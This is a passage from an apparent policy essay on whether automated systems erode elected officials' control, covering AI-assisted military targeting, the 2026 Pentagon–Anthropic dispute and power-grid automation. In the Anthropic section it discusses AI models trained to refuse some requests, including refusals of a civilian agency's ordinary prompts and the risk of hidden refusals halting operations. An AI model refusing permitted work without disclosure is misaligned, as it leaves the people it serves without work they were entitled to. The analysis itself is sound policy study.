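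Suppose that a proper review takes 30 minutes, enough time to read the file, look at a recent image, search for civilians nearby and check at least one fact against a separate source. Suppose also that 20 reviewers, as many people as the 18th Airborne Corps had in its whole targeting cell, each review targets for ten hours a day.

| Targets a day | Time for each target with 20 reviewers | Reviewers needed for 30 minutes each |
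|---|---|---|
| 342, the average over 38 days in Iran | 35 minutes | 18 |
| 1,000, roughly the first day in Iran | 12 minutes | 50 |
| 5,000, five times the first day | 2.4 minutes | 250 |

The table shows that a small staff could manage the average day but not the busiest days. It does not show that anyone skimped on review in Iran. Central Command has not said how many reviewers it had, but the number was probably well above 20, and it could have reviewed many fixed targets before the war. The last row is a guess at what language models might do, based on an anonymous intelligence official quoted by CSIS, who credits them with a further fivefold increase in targeting speed.

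At 20 seconds per target, the same 20 people could approve 36,000 targets in a day, nearly all of the 37,000 people Lavender had reportedly marked. At 30 minutes per target, the full list would take them about three months.

Human approval becomes a formality when it stops changing which targets get hit. Suppose that 50 of a day's 1,000 targets are mistakes, and that reviewers find 40 of them if they have 30 minutes for each target, 20 if they have 12 minutes, and 2 if they have 20 seconds. At 20 seconds per target, the army would strike 48 of the 50 wrong targets, compared with all 50 if no one reviewed them. The formal procedure would be the same at all three speeds, with reviewers signing every strike order.

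An outsider couldn't judge the quality of review from the rejection rate alone, because a low rate could mean either that reviewers barely check the targets or that few targets are wrong. A better test would be to add some targets known to be wrong, such as a mislabeled hospital, and count how many the reviewers catch before anyone can act on them. Airports test their screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans.

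The file on the school at Minab called it a military building, and a reviewer who spent half an hour on the file alone would have had little reason to doubt that description. To catch the error, the reviewer would have needed a source that did not depend on the file. Several existed, including Iranian business listings that named the school.

### Who trusts the machine

Reviewers with enough time may still defer to the software. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, tested this in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants tried to identify aircraft, received a recommendation from either a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answer. The experiment also varied how well tested or competent the adviser was said to be.

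People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust its advice. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. Trust in AI also depended on the difficulty of the task and people's confidence in their own ability.

If officers behave the same way, a short training course might make them trust a targeting system more than they should. That is far from certain, because the participants were members of the public and nobody would die if they were wrong. Trained officers may be more careful, or they may be more tired and under more pressure from commanders. The experiment also doesn't show whether people were wrong to defer when they did, since following the machine is sensible when it is right more often than the person.

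Grief may also lead reviewers to defer to the system. One Lavender user said that everyone in his unit had lost people in the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, and that he trusted a "statistical mechanism" more than a grieving soldier. His reason is serious, but it also means that he no longer trusted his own judgement, which is the only thing a reviewer adds.

Language models could strengthen this tendency. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, argue that fluent answers lead people to credit the software with reasoning and ethical reflection, and so to defer to it more. An officer may find a yellow box easier to question than a well-written explanation of why a building is a legitimate target.

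### What politicians control

Politicians seldom approve individual targets. President Lyndon Johnson reviewed lists of targets at his Tuesday lunches during the Vietnam War, but no president could review 1,000 a day. Elected officials control targeting mainly by deciding the aims of the war, which categories of target forces may attack, and how much harm to civilians to accept. A large number of targets can weaken each of these controls even when everyone follows orders.

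Categories get looser as a list gets longer. The White House's count for Iran included 1,450 "industrial base" targets. A president who approves that category may be picturing missile factories. The first fifty targets may fit that description, but the last fifty might include a firm that makes ball bearings for both missiles and washing machines. With 1,450 entries, a politician is unlikely to be the one who decides whether that firm belongs on the list.

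Limits on civilian harm usually apply to each strike, so the total harm they allow depends on the number of strikes. Suppose a minister permits strikes that are each expected to kill up to five civilians. At 20 strikes a day, this rule allows up to 100 expected civilian deaths a day, and at 1,000 strikes it allows up to 5,000. Most strikes would fall well below the limit, but the minister might have set a lower one if she had known how many strikes there would be.

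In Gaza, according to Abraham's sources, the army at first accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza* (Arab News, 2024) quotes one source describing strikes with civilian deaths "in the high double digits, if not low triple digits". If ministers decided how many civilian deaths to accept, they controlled the policy, however terrible it was. But if intelligence officers decided and ministers never asked, an important political decision had moved to unelected officers. There is little public evidence of who decided.

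The supply of targets can influence the aims of a war. Ynet reports that one of Abraham's sources recalled constant pressure to provide more targets. An army with only human analysts might have had to concentrate on a few hundred senior commanders. A list of 37,000 targets makes it practical to hunt junior members one by one, often in their family homes. This is a different kind of war, and a cabinet ought to discuss it before it begins.

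Both governments may have got the targeting they wanted. Israel's leaders had publicly promised to destroy Hamas, and Lavender helped them try, if it worked as the officers say. No report describes a minister or president who tried to slow the targeting and failed. So far, there is evidence that elected officials could stop paying attention to decisions that are theirs to make, but none that they would be blocked if they tried to intervene.

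### The case for AI in targeting

Supporters of these systems argue that they can make war more accurate, and Minab is a strong example for their case. Albergotti thinks AI probably would not have made that error, because software can process far more information than a human analyst and even an internet search could have revealed the school. Some targeting experts want software to check every target against public sources such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. Central Command has since tightened its procedures and now uses AI more widely to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*.

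A check of this kind is safer than software that proposes targets, because it can cast doubt on a target but cannot add one. It would also use a source that does not inherit errors from the military's own databases. The main risk is that reviewers come to treat the absence of a warning as proof that a target is safe to strike, even though many schools and clinics in a poor or isolated country do not appear on any public map.

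AI could also give analysts more time to think. Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, recalled that analysts once spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. In a ten-hour shift, that leaves 18 minutes for analysis. If software halved the time spent gathering data, analysts would have just over five hours. Each target would then get about 1.7 times as much analysis as before if there were ten times as many targets, but only about a third as much if there were fifty times as many.

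Whether AI makes targeting more careful therefore depends on how commanders use the time it saves. They can examine the same number of targets more closely, attack many more, or reduce staff. The published figures for Maven highlight more targets and fewer people, with little on closer examination.

The evidence on accuracy is thin and partly out of date. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. CSIS reports that Maven has improved dramatically since then, so the gap may have closed. But recognising an object is only part of the task, because a model can correctly identify a two-storey building with a walled yard without identifying it as a school.

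Defenders have a stronger argument about records. When analysts worked from printouts and nine separate systems, an investigator would have struggled to reconstruct what an officer knew. A single system can log which evidence the officer opened, how long she looked at it and when she approved the strike. Anyone with the log could calculate the average time officers spent reviewing evidence over a whole war.

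These records are hard to get. More than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary in March to ask how far the military had used AI in Iran. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that the UN investigators wrote to Washington three times about Minab and received no reply. An administration that withholds such records is not itself shut out of a reserved domain, because it is elected and could publish them. But its successors and Congress may find it hard to control a practice they have never been able to examine.

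### Applying the four tests

Targeting meets the speed test only for targets that move, such as a missile launcher that will drive away in ten minutes. A government can take days to decide whether to bomb a factory. The pace in Iran was largely a choice, though commanders had a reason for it, since Iran could have used any delay to repair its defences or hide its weapons. But once a campaign reaches 1,000 targets a day, a minister who tries to examine even a tenth of them personally will quickly fall behind.

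Opacity is a greater problem, especially when the target is a person. Anyone with a recent photograph can check whether a building is a school, but it is much harder to check whether a dead man was a militant. If the army counts him as one because Lavender marked him, any mistake will never appear in its statistics. Regular audits by people who did not use the system's scores would help, provided someone outside the targeting staff could see the results.

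The United States is becoming dependent on Maven, which CSIS estimates has about 80,000 users. In March 2026 the Pentagon made it a permanent programme, and its 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system. If the exercise figures are typical, keeping the same pace with the old methods would take a hundred times as many people. The simpler fallback is to strike fewer targets, which a president could accept more easily in a war of choice than in one where American cities or troops were under heavy attack.

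Of the four cases so far, this one involves the most policy in its routine work, because every entry on the list involves a judgement about who may be killed and how many others may die as well. As with the border gates, the software's settings contain some of these judgements. Lowering the threshold score for suspects by a few points could add thousands of names without a new order from the cabinet.

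Any practical veto would probably belong to the commanders and intelligence officers who choose those settings, with Palantir gaining influence as the supplier. Elected officials could limit their power by deciding how long a proper review takes, counting the trained reviewers, and forbidding more strikes in a day than those people can examine. With 50 reviewers and the assumptions above, the limit would be 1,000 strikes a day. Commanders would object that the enemy observes no such limit, and in some wars a government might have to agree.

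## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026 the US government ordered its agencies to stop using Claude, Anthropic's language model, because the company would not let the armed forces use it for every lawful purpose. By then Claude was part of the Maven targeting system and of many contractors' products. The dispute is therefore rare evidence of what happens when a government tries to remove an AI system its forces already use.

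### What the military used Claude for

The fullest public account of the dispute is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California decided one of Anthropic's two lawsuits. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. Contractors also built Claude into products they sold to the government.

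Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its commercial ones. They allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. While those limits were in force, the Pentagon granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million. Lin found that the Pentagon identified no supply-chain risk from Anthropic before March 2026.

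### The demand for every lawful use

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI services.

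The dispute worsened after an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about its use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Media reports in the court record link the question to the capture of Venezuela's president on 3 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating with Anthropic, wrote that the question raised concerns that the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use of Claude, and Michael identified nothing that Anthropic had done to stop it.

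Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the Pentagon. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept his terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February.

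The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth accused the company of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He also forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, though government lawyers later conceded that this order had no basis in statute. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The following morning, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

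### Two rulings under two laws

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, and challenges to them went to different courts.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence authorisation act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk covered | An "adversary" sabotaging or subverting a national security system | "Any person" manipulating a product so as to deny its function |
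| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

Lin held that Section 3252 is aimed at covert acts such as planting malicious code, and that a company does not become a saboteur by openly insisting on contract terms. She thought a real fear of sabotage did not fit with Hegseth's threat to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, or with Michael's decision to keep negotiating after calling the company hostile. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. Her ruling also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but she stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

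In the appeals court, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Under this reading, the way Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior could create a risk that the law covers, even if Anthropic has "noble intentions". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" requires deliberate subversion because it appears in a list with words such as "sabotage". She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same designation.

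The two rulings are compatible on the statutes, because the same conduct can fall outside one statute's narrow definition and inside another's broad one. Bot Mutiny reports that the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about Section 3252. The rulings are much harder to reconcile on the Constitution. Lin saw retaliation for speech, while the majority thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term. Lin also found no urgency that would excuse acting before hearing from the company, while the majority accepted that there was some. In practice, civilian agencies can use Claude and contractors can use it in work for other customers, but the Pentagon can keep it out of military work.

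On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by mid-November, when Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

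### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's first argument is about democratic control. Voters choose the president, and Congress writes the laws on war and surveillance, but a supplier's terms add limits that no elected official chose. Hegseth objected to "unelected tech executives" deciding such things, much as Valenzuela objected to generals doing so.

The Pentagon also had a practical argument. A ship's crew facing a swarm of attack boats might be unable to approve each shot. It is debatable whether letting software choose the targets would count as "lethal autonomous warfare", and the crew would have no time to settle the question. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration, accepts that a company may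 criticise the government and decline its business. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) he objects to the operational uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful uses. A government lawyer also told the appeals court of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

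Anthropic argued that a manufacturer knows how its product fails. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that the proposed limits were based on the company's knowledge of its models and did not question military expertise. He also argued that AI enables surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency might lawfully obtain a person's travel records, purchases and public posts, but no team of analysts could combine them for every resident. An AI system might be able to, so a promise to stay within the law would offer less protection than it used to.

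Anthropic also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Its lawyer told the appeals court that a government that distrusts a model can simply stop buying it.

Anthropic has a stronger case for its limit on autonomous weapons than for its limit on surveillance. The weapons limit was mainly a warning about what the product could do safely, and the company was well placed to give it. The surveillance limit depended largely on a view of what the law ought to allow. That is for Congress to decide, although a company does not have to sell its product for a purpose it opposes.

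The strength of the Pentagon's democratic argument depends largely on how hard it was to replace Claude. The argument would be very strong against a supplier the Pentagon could not replace, because that supplier's terms would in effect bind the government. It is weaker if officials can reject the terms and buy from a competitor.

### Replacing Claude

Some civilian agencies dropped Claude quickly. The government's personnel office blocked access immediately, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. The Pentagon took much longer. Hegseth required Anthropic to keep supplying the Pentagon for up to six months, and in early March the department's chief information officer gave its components 180 days to remove the company's products from all systems and networks.

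The Pentagon was still using Claude, as part of Maven, when the United States attacked Iran the day after the ban. In his announcement, Trump said of Anthropic's technology, "We don't need it", but he also threatened the company with criminal consequences if it did not help during the phase-out.

An office worker who loses one chatbot can open another the same afternoon. A military system needs a model that has passed security tests and evaluations, and engineers have to connect it to the same data and check that it does the same job. The Pentagon's search for replacements went roughly as follows:

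- **27 February:** OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).
- **June:** The Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace Claude on classified systems, as Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reports.
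- **11 September:** The Pentagon expected to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic by October and had begun to deploy frontier models tuned for military use, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

The 180 days ran out at the start of September, so the classified work was about a month late. The whole switch was due to take about seven months. The lawsuits may have slowed it, but probably not by much, because Lin's late March order suspending the ban expressly let the Pentagon switch suppliers, and in April the appeals court refused to suspend the other designation. It is unclear what the switch cost, or whether the new models did the work as well as Anthropic's.

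The government apparently did not know exactly where it was using Claude. Three days after the ban, the health department told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". The appeals court accepted that examining every contractor's use of Claude would bring "delay, expense, and uncertainty", and treated this as a reason for the Pentagon to break with Anthropic completely. Trade associations told Lin that their members might have to re-engineer products to keep their military contracts.

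These facts suggest that the Pentagon depended on Claude for months but not for years. If Trump had ordered its immediate removal on 27 February, commanders would have gone to war the next day with a gap in their targeting software or a hurried substitute. He did not, so nobody knows how much this would have hampered them.

The government also continued to seek Anthropic's latest work. In April, White House officials discussed working with the company on its new model, Mythos. According to news reports in the court record, the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun using it.

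The Pentagon replaced Claude with other language models, not with people. The episode therefore shows how much the Pentagon depended on one supplier. Having several others available reduced that dependence. The episode gives little idea of how the armed forces would cope without any language model.

### Contract, technical control and training

A supplier can limit how its model is used through a contract, technical control, or training. Suppose an officer asks the model to pick and attack targets all night without human approval, and the supplier forbids this.

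If a limit on a model's use exists only in a contract, the model still does what the officer asks. The supplier can complain, sue or end the agreement, but only if it finds out. Anthropic probably would not have found out, because it could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude. Lin called Anthropic's usage policy "a purely contractual limit" that the company had no technical means to enforce.

A supplier with technical control could block the request or switch the model off. In the memorandum justifying the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Lin found that Anthropic could not do this, because it has no access to a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and the Pentagon decides when to install a new one. By the summer, government lawyers had stopped relying on Michael's claim.

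With a trained limit, the developer has trained the model to refuse such requests, so it can refuse one without anyone at the company knowing. The closest example in the case involves a civilian agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In 2025 it used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Those refusals may have come from training or from a separate safety filter. Lin describes no case of Claude Gov refusing a military request.

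The dispute therefore tested only the contractual limit, but the appeals court was also concerned about limits trained into the models. Anthropic had said that it had no remote "kill switch". The majority replied that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber", meaning that it needs new versions, which Anthropic shapes through training. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations.

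Lin put more faith in testing, because the Pentagon tries out each model on realistic prompts before deploying it. Testing is good at finding common refusals but poor at finding rare ones. Suppose a model refuses 1 in 10,000 requests of some kind. The chance of seeing at least one refusal in 1,000 tests is

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.10, or about 10%.

If a model refused one in 10,000 requests of a certain kind, a tester would need about 30,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing a refusal. If the armed forces then made a million such requests, they would get about 100 refusals. An officer at a desk could rephrase the question, but a refusal in the middle of a fast automated operation might do real damage.

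The Pentagon's worry about hidden limits is reasonable, but it applies to every supplier. The government conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. By excluding Anthropic, the Pentagon loses a supplier that was open about its limits and still has the same problem testing OpenAI's models.

Even without a kill switch, a company can gain influence by withholding its next model. Armed forces that had to keep using last year's model could quickly fall behind, as the British tests of OpenAI's models suggest. The company loses this influence once a competitor has a model of similar quality.

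### Applying the four tests

The dispute did not meet the speed test, because officials negotiated for months and set the deadline themselves. A requirement to call Anthropic during an operation could have met it, as could a refusal trained into the model, which takes effect before anyone can object.

Any official could read the contract's two prohibitions and decide whether to accept them. The model's opacity was a problem because nobody can read a model's training in the same way, although the Pentagon can compare the model's answers with those of a rival.

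The Pentagon met the dependence test for a while, because it was unwilling to stop using Claude at once even after calling Anthropic a threat to national security. By September it was close to removing Claude from classified work. In Chile, by comparison, Pinochet stayed in command of the army for years after President Aylwin asked him to resign.

The dispute involves major policy questions. Elected officials would certainly want to decide whether the state may conduct mass surveillance of its citizens and whether machines may kill without human approval.

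The episode shows a state overriding a supplier's limits rather than a supplier exercising a veto. Anthropic had an ordinary legal right to refuse new terms, and nobody has shown that its refusal stopped or delayed a military operation. The Pentagon found suppliers it preferred and punished Anthropic for refusing. If Henderson is right about the pressure on other suppliers, fewer of them will write limits into contracts, where officials can see them. A company that still wanted limits could train them into its model without announcing them. The appeals court's reading of the law might let the Pentagon exclude that company too, but only after someone discovered the limits.

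## Electricity grids

An electricity grid stores very little power, so power stations have to produce almost exactly what customers use at every moment. If supply and demand drift too far apart, equipment disconnects automatically within seconds, which can black out a whole country. Automatic controls have handled the grid's fastest adjustments for decades, since long before anyone proposed using AI. Grids are therefore a good test of whether a government can hand over the fast work and keep the political choices.

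### How a grid stays stable

European grids run at 50 hertz (Hz), a frequency that depends on how fast the generators spin. When customers use more power than the generators supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls. Four layers of protection limit the fall.

Stored rotational energy, or inertia, acts first. As heavy turbines and generators slow, they release some of this energy into the grid. This is a physical effect that nobody has to trigger, and it gives the other layers time to act.

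When the grid's frequency falls, participating power stations automatically begin to respond within a few seconds. A controller at each station measures the frequency and raises output in proportion to the fall.

Balancing a grid from a central control room takes minutes. Software calculates how much more power the grid needs and sends instructions to power stations, while human operators start extra plants or change the flow to neighbouring countries.

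As a last resort, relays (switches triggered by a measurement) automatically disconnect blocks of customers when the grid's frequency drops to set levels, starting at 49 Hz in continental Europe. They act within a fraction of a second, which in a severe failure is well before central balancing can respond.

A short formula gives the speed of the initial fall:

fall in Hz per second = normal frequency × lost share of power ÷ (2 × inertia constant)

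The inertia constant is the number of seconds for which the stored rotational energy could supply the grid's full output. The 2 is there because this energy depends on the square of the speed, so slowing by 1% releases about 2% of it. Suppose a 50 Hz grid with an inertia constant of 2 seconds loses 10% of its power:

50 × 0.10 ÷ (2 × 2) = 1.25 Hz per second

If nothing responded, the frequency would fall to 49 Hz in 0.8 seconds. With an inertia constant of 5 seconds, it would fall by 0.5 Hz per second and take 2 seconds to reach 49 Hz. Solar panels and most wind turbines connect through electronics and add little inertia unless engineers program them to imitate it, so a grid that relies on them has less time to respond.

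Losing 10% of production can exceed a grid's reserves. The research institute EPRI (2025) put Spanish and Portuguese production at about 37 gigawatts (GW) on the day of the 2025 blackout, so a 10% loss would have been 3.7 GW. Reserves there could cover a loss of 2 GW, about the output of two nuclear reactors.

Learned systems, which derive their behaviour from data instead of following rules that engineers wrote, have little to add to the first two layers. A simple proportional rule already works well for generators, and engineers can prove properties of it. Central balancing depends on forecasts, and learned systems often forecast better. Disconnection still mostly follows fixed thresholds, but this could change. The US government laboratory PNNL lists a project on emergency control by deep reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, usually in simulation.

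### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power completely in Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years. European law requires an expert panel to investigate such events, and the 49-member panel published its conclusions in March 2026. *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, summarises them.

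This failure began when voltage, the electrical pressure on the lines, rose so high that power stations disconnected to avoid damage. The frequency calculation applies to a different kind of failure. Operators control voltage partly through reactive power, which moves back and forth between pieces of equipment without doing useful work. Absorbing reactive power lowers the voltage. Many power stations can absorb it, and so can shunt reactors, which are large coils that operators connect to the grid when needed.

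Two oscillations, in which power swung rhythmically across the network, came first. Operators in Spain and France calmed them by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, but this also raised the voltage in Spain. POWER Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* gives the sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 to 12:08 | First oscillation, mainly in Spain and Portugal |
| 12:19 to 12:22 | Second oscillation, across continental Europe |
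| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts rising at many points in Spain |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, taking 355 megawatts (MW) with it |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW of solar power disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | A further 928 MW of wind and solar power disconnects |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France stops, and the grid collapses |

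The peninsula's grid lost synchronism only 22 seconds after the disconnection near Granada. The plants that disconnected had been absorbing reactive power, so each loss pushed the voltage higher and made the next one more likely. Like the forty hospitals in the cyber defence example, each plant acted to protect itself, and the combined effect was to shut down the region.

The panel found multiple causes. Spanish rules had renewable plants absorb reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, so they absorbed less when their output fell, regardless of the voltage. Several conventional plants absorbed less than expected under the rules. Some plants had safety settings that disconnected them too early. Spain also allowed its main lines to reach 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in most of Europe, and required some plants to stay connected only up to 435, which left no margin.

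Operators could manage the oscillations, which lasted minutes, but not the final cascade. At 12:32 only about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was in use, partly because operators had disconnected some reactors when the voltage dipped during the oscillations. Someone had to reconnect each one by hand, and there wasn't time. Operators had also asked for a plant to help control the voltage, but it could not start before the collapse, according to the Spanish government's inquiry as reported in Industrial News' *Iberia blackout caused by ‘overvoltage’ and ‘chain reaction’ says Spain*.

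Automatic disconnection of customers worked as designed but did not help, because it protects against a shortage of power, and cutting off demand tends to raise the voltage further. More inertia would not have prevented the collapse either, according to the panel's simulations.

The companies involved disagree about responsibility. Red Eléctrica (2025), which operates the Spanish grid, says that power stations disconnected incorrectly and failed to control voltage as the rules required. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) puts more weight on the control room. It counts more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning, and notes that the software that operators typically use to check for danger refreshes only every 5 to 15 minutes, so after several quick changes its analysis may be out of date. Iberdrola and Endesa, which own Spanish power stations,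 paid for this review. The investigation panel, whose leaders came from unaffected grid operators, supports parts of both accounts and does not assign liability.

The panel did not list AI among the causes, and it proposed ordinary automation to fix the slow reactors. France already switches about half of its comparable equipment automatically, according to EPRI. In Sweden in 2022, 35 such devices switched automatically in quick succession during a seven-second fault and helped prevent a collapse. A fixed rule can handle this switching without taking away any decision that officials would want to make.

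### What AI does in control rooms

Grid operators use AI mostly for prediction. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes how AI is used at the operator that manages about 90% of Texas's electricity demand. ERCOT's machine-learning models forecast how much charge batteries hold and how much power large flexible users will take, and detect unusual market prices. ERCOT describes real-time recommendations to operators as a possible use of AI, not one it already relies on. It considers language models promising as support tools but too unreliable for critical work without expert oversight.

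Dziho (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a presentation for the body that monitors grid reliability in Texas, lists uses of AI that include inspecting lines with drones, forecasting demand and finding trees that threaten cables. He summarizes AI as "not a replacement for engineers or operators". He also trained a small model to find points on a network where the voltage was at risk, and it missed 5 of the 21 at-risk points. The demonstration was only for teaching, but it shows why an operator would want a second source before acting on such a warning.

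Real-time advice and AI agents are the next step. According to Larson's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (2026), the US Energy Department is funding tools that would support operators in real time. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) reviews research on agents that take a request in ordinary language, run specialist grid software and coordinate the steps of a task. An operator might ask such an agent which line to reconnect and receive a tested switching plan. The review also describes new kinds of failure that arise when agents that interpret requests are connected to critical equipment. None of this is evidence that an agent has switched a public grid on its own.

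Regulators don't yet know how widely utilities use AI. On 17 September 2026 New York's Public Service Commission gave electric, gas and water utilities 60 days to list every use of AI in their operations. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that the commission sees a risk in "growing dependency". According to a post on Energy Central, American security standards for the grid offer little guidance because most of them predate generative AI and neither allow nor forbid it.

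### Who goes dark, who cuts back and who pays

Choosing which users to disconnect is the most obviously political decision. In April 2025 the automatic schemes cut off pumps and ordinary customers in Spain and Portugal, as well as industrial users in Portugal, according to the extract from the panel's report in gruizlegal's *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026). Pumps that push water uphill for storage are an easy choice, since hardly anyone notices when they stop. After that, somebody has to decide whether a factory or a suburb loses power first, and which hospitals, water works and homes with medical equipment the scheme should spare.

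Texas faced a slower version in February 2021. Record cold drove demand to 69 GW, above the 67 GW planners had assumed for an extreme winter (Kroposki 2025, *Generative AI for Grid Operations*). Freezing also shut down much of the supply, and controlled cuts left millions of people without power, many for days. Utilities made the shortage worse by cutting power to some of the gas facilities that supplied power stations. Those facilities were missing from the list of critical customers, which officials had had years to correct.

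Data centres are a newer problem. NERC (2026), which sets North America's reliability standards, reports that large computing sites there have repeatedly disconnected from the grid without warning since 2022, in ways that planning studies did not predict. A sudden fall in demand unbalances the grid just as the loss of a power station does. An update from PJM (2026), which runs the largest American grid, describes swings within seconds that leave "little or no room for real-time responses".

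Engineers can limit the swings, but governments have to decide whether data centres must also use less power during a shortage. This would make AI companies share the burden, while households may otherwise pay for more power stations or face more power cuts. A 2025 Texas law requires utilities to be able to reduce the demand of very large new users in an emergency.

The amount of reserve to buy is just as political, though voters rarely hear about it. James Robb, the head of NERC, told Congress that American demand is growing faster than supply (*Testimony of James B. Robb*, 2026). Suppose extra reserve costs €100 million a year and would prevent one national blackout every 20 years. It is worth buying if a blackout does more than €2 billion of damage. An economist can estimate the lost production, but somebody still has to put a value on the deaths and decide whether to charge every household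 the same or charge the largest users more.

Officials have time to make all of these decisions. The New York Public Service Commission's *Order Instituting Proceeding and Soliciting Comments* (2026) opened a proceeding on large electricity users in February 2026. About 11.9 GW of large-user projects were waiting to connect to the grid, and the commission planned rounds of comments, a conference and a white paper (Best Law Firms, *NYPSC Institutes Proceeding on Large-Load Interconnection Reform*). In April, NERC proposed bringing computing sites of 20 MW and above under its standards (Climate Solutions Law, *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments*, 2026). The related standards were still in development in September (Mali, *Reliability Compliance Update*, 2026).

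### How well speed separates engineering from politics

On this evidence, the grid decisions made in less than a second seem to be about physics, while decisions about people take months. If that were always true, engineers could automate as much as they liked without taking authority from elected officials.

Some automatic responses on a grid are purely technical, such as switching a shunt reactor or raising a generator's output when the frequency falls. Disconnecting customers is only partly technical. The relay acts in a fraction of a second, but it carries out a political choice that someone made earlier, when they assigned a neighbourhood to the first block to be disconnected. Officials keep control as long as they can read the list of blocks and change it. Conditions favour this kind of pre-authorisation because the list is short enough to understand and the relay has no discretion.

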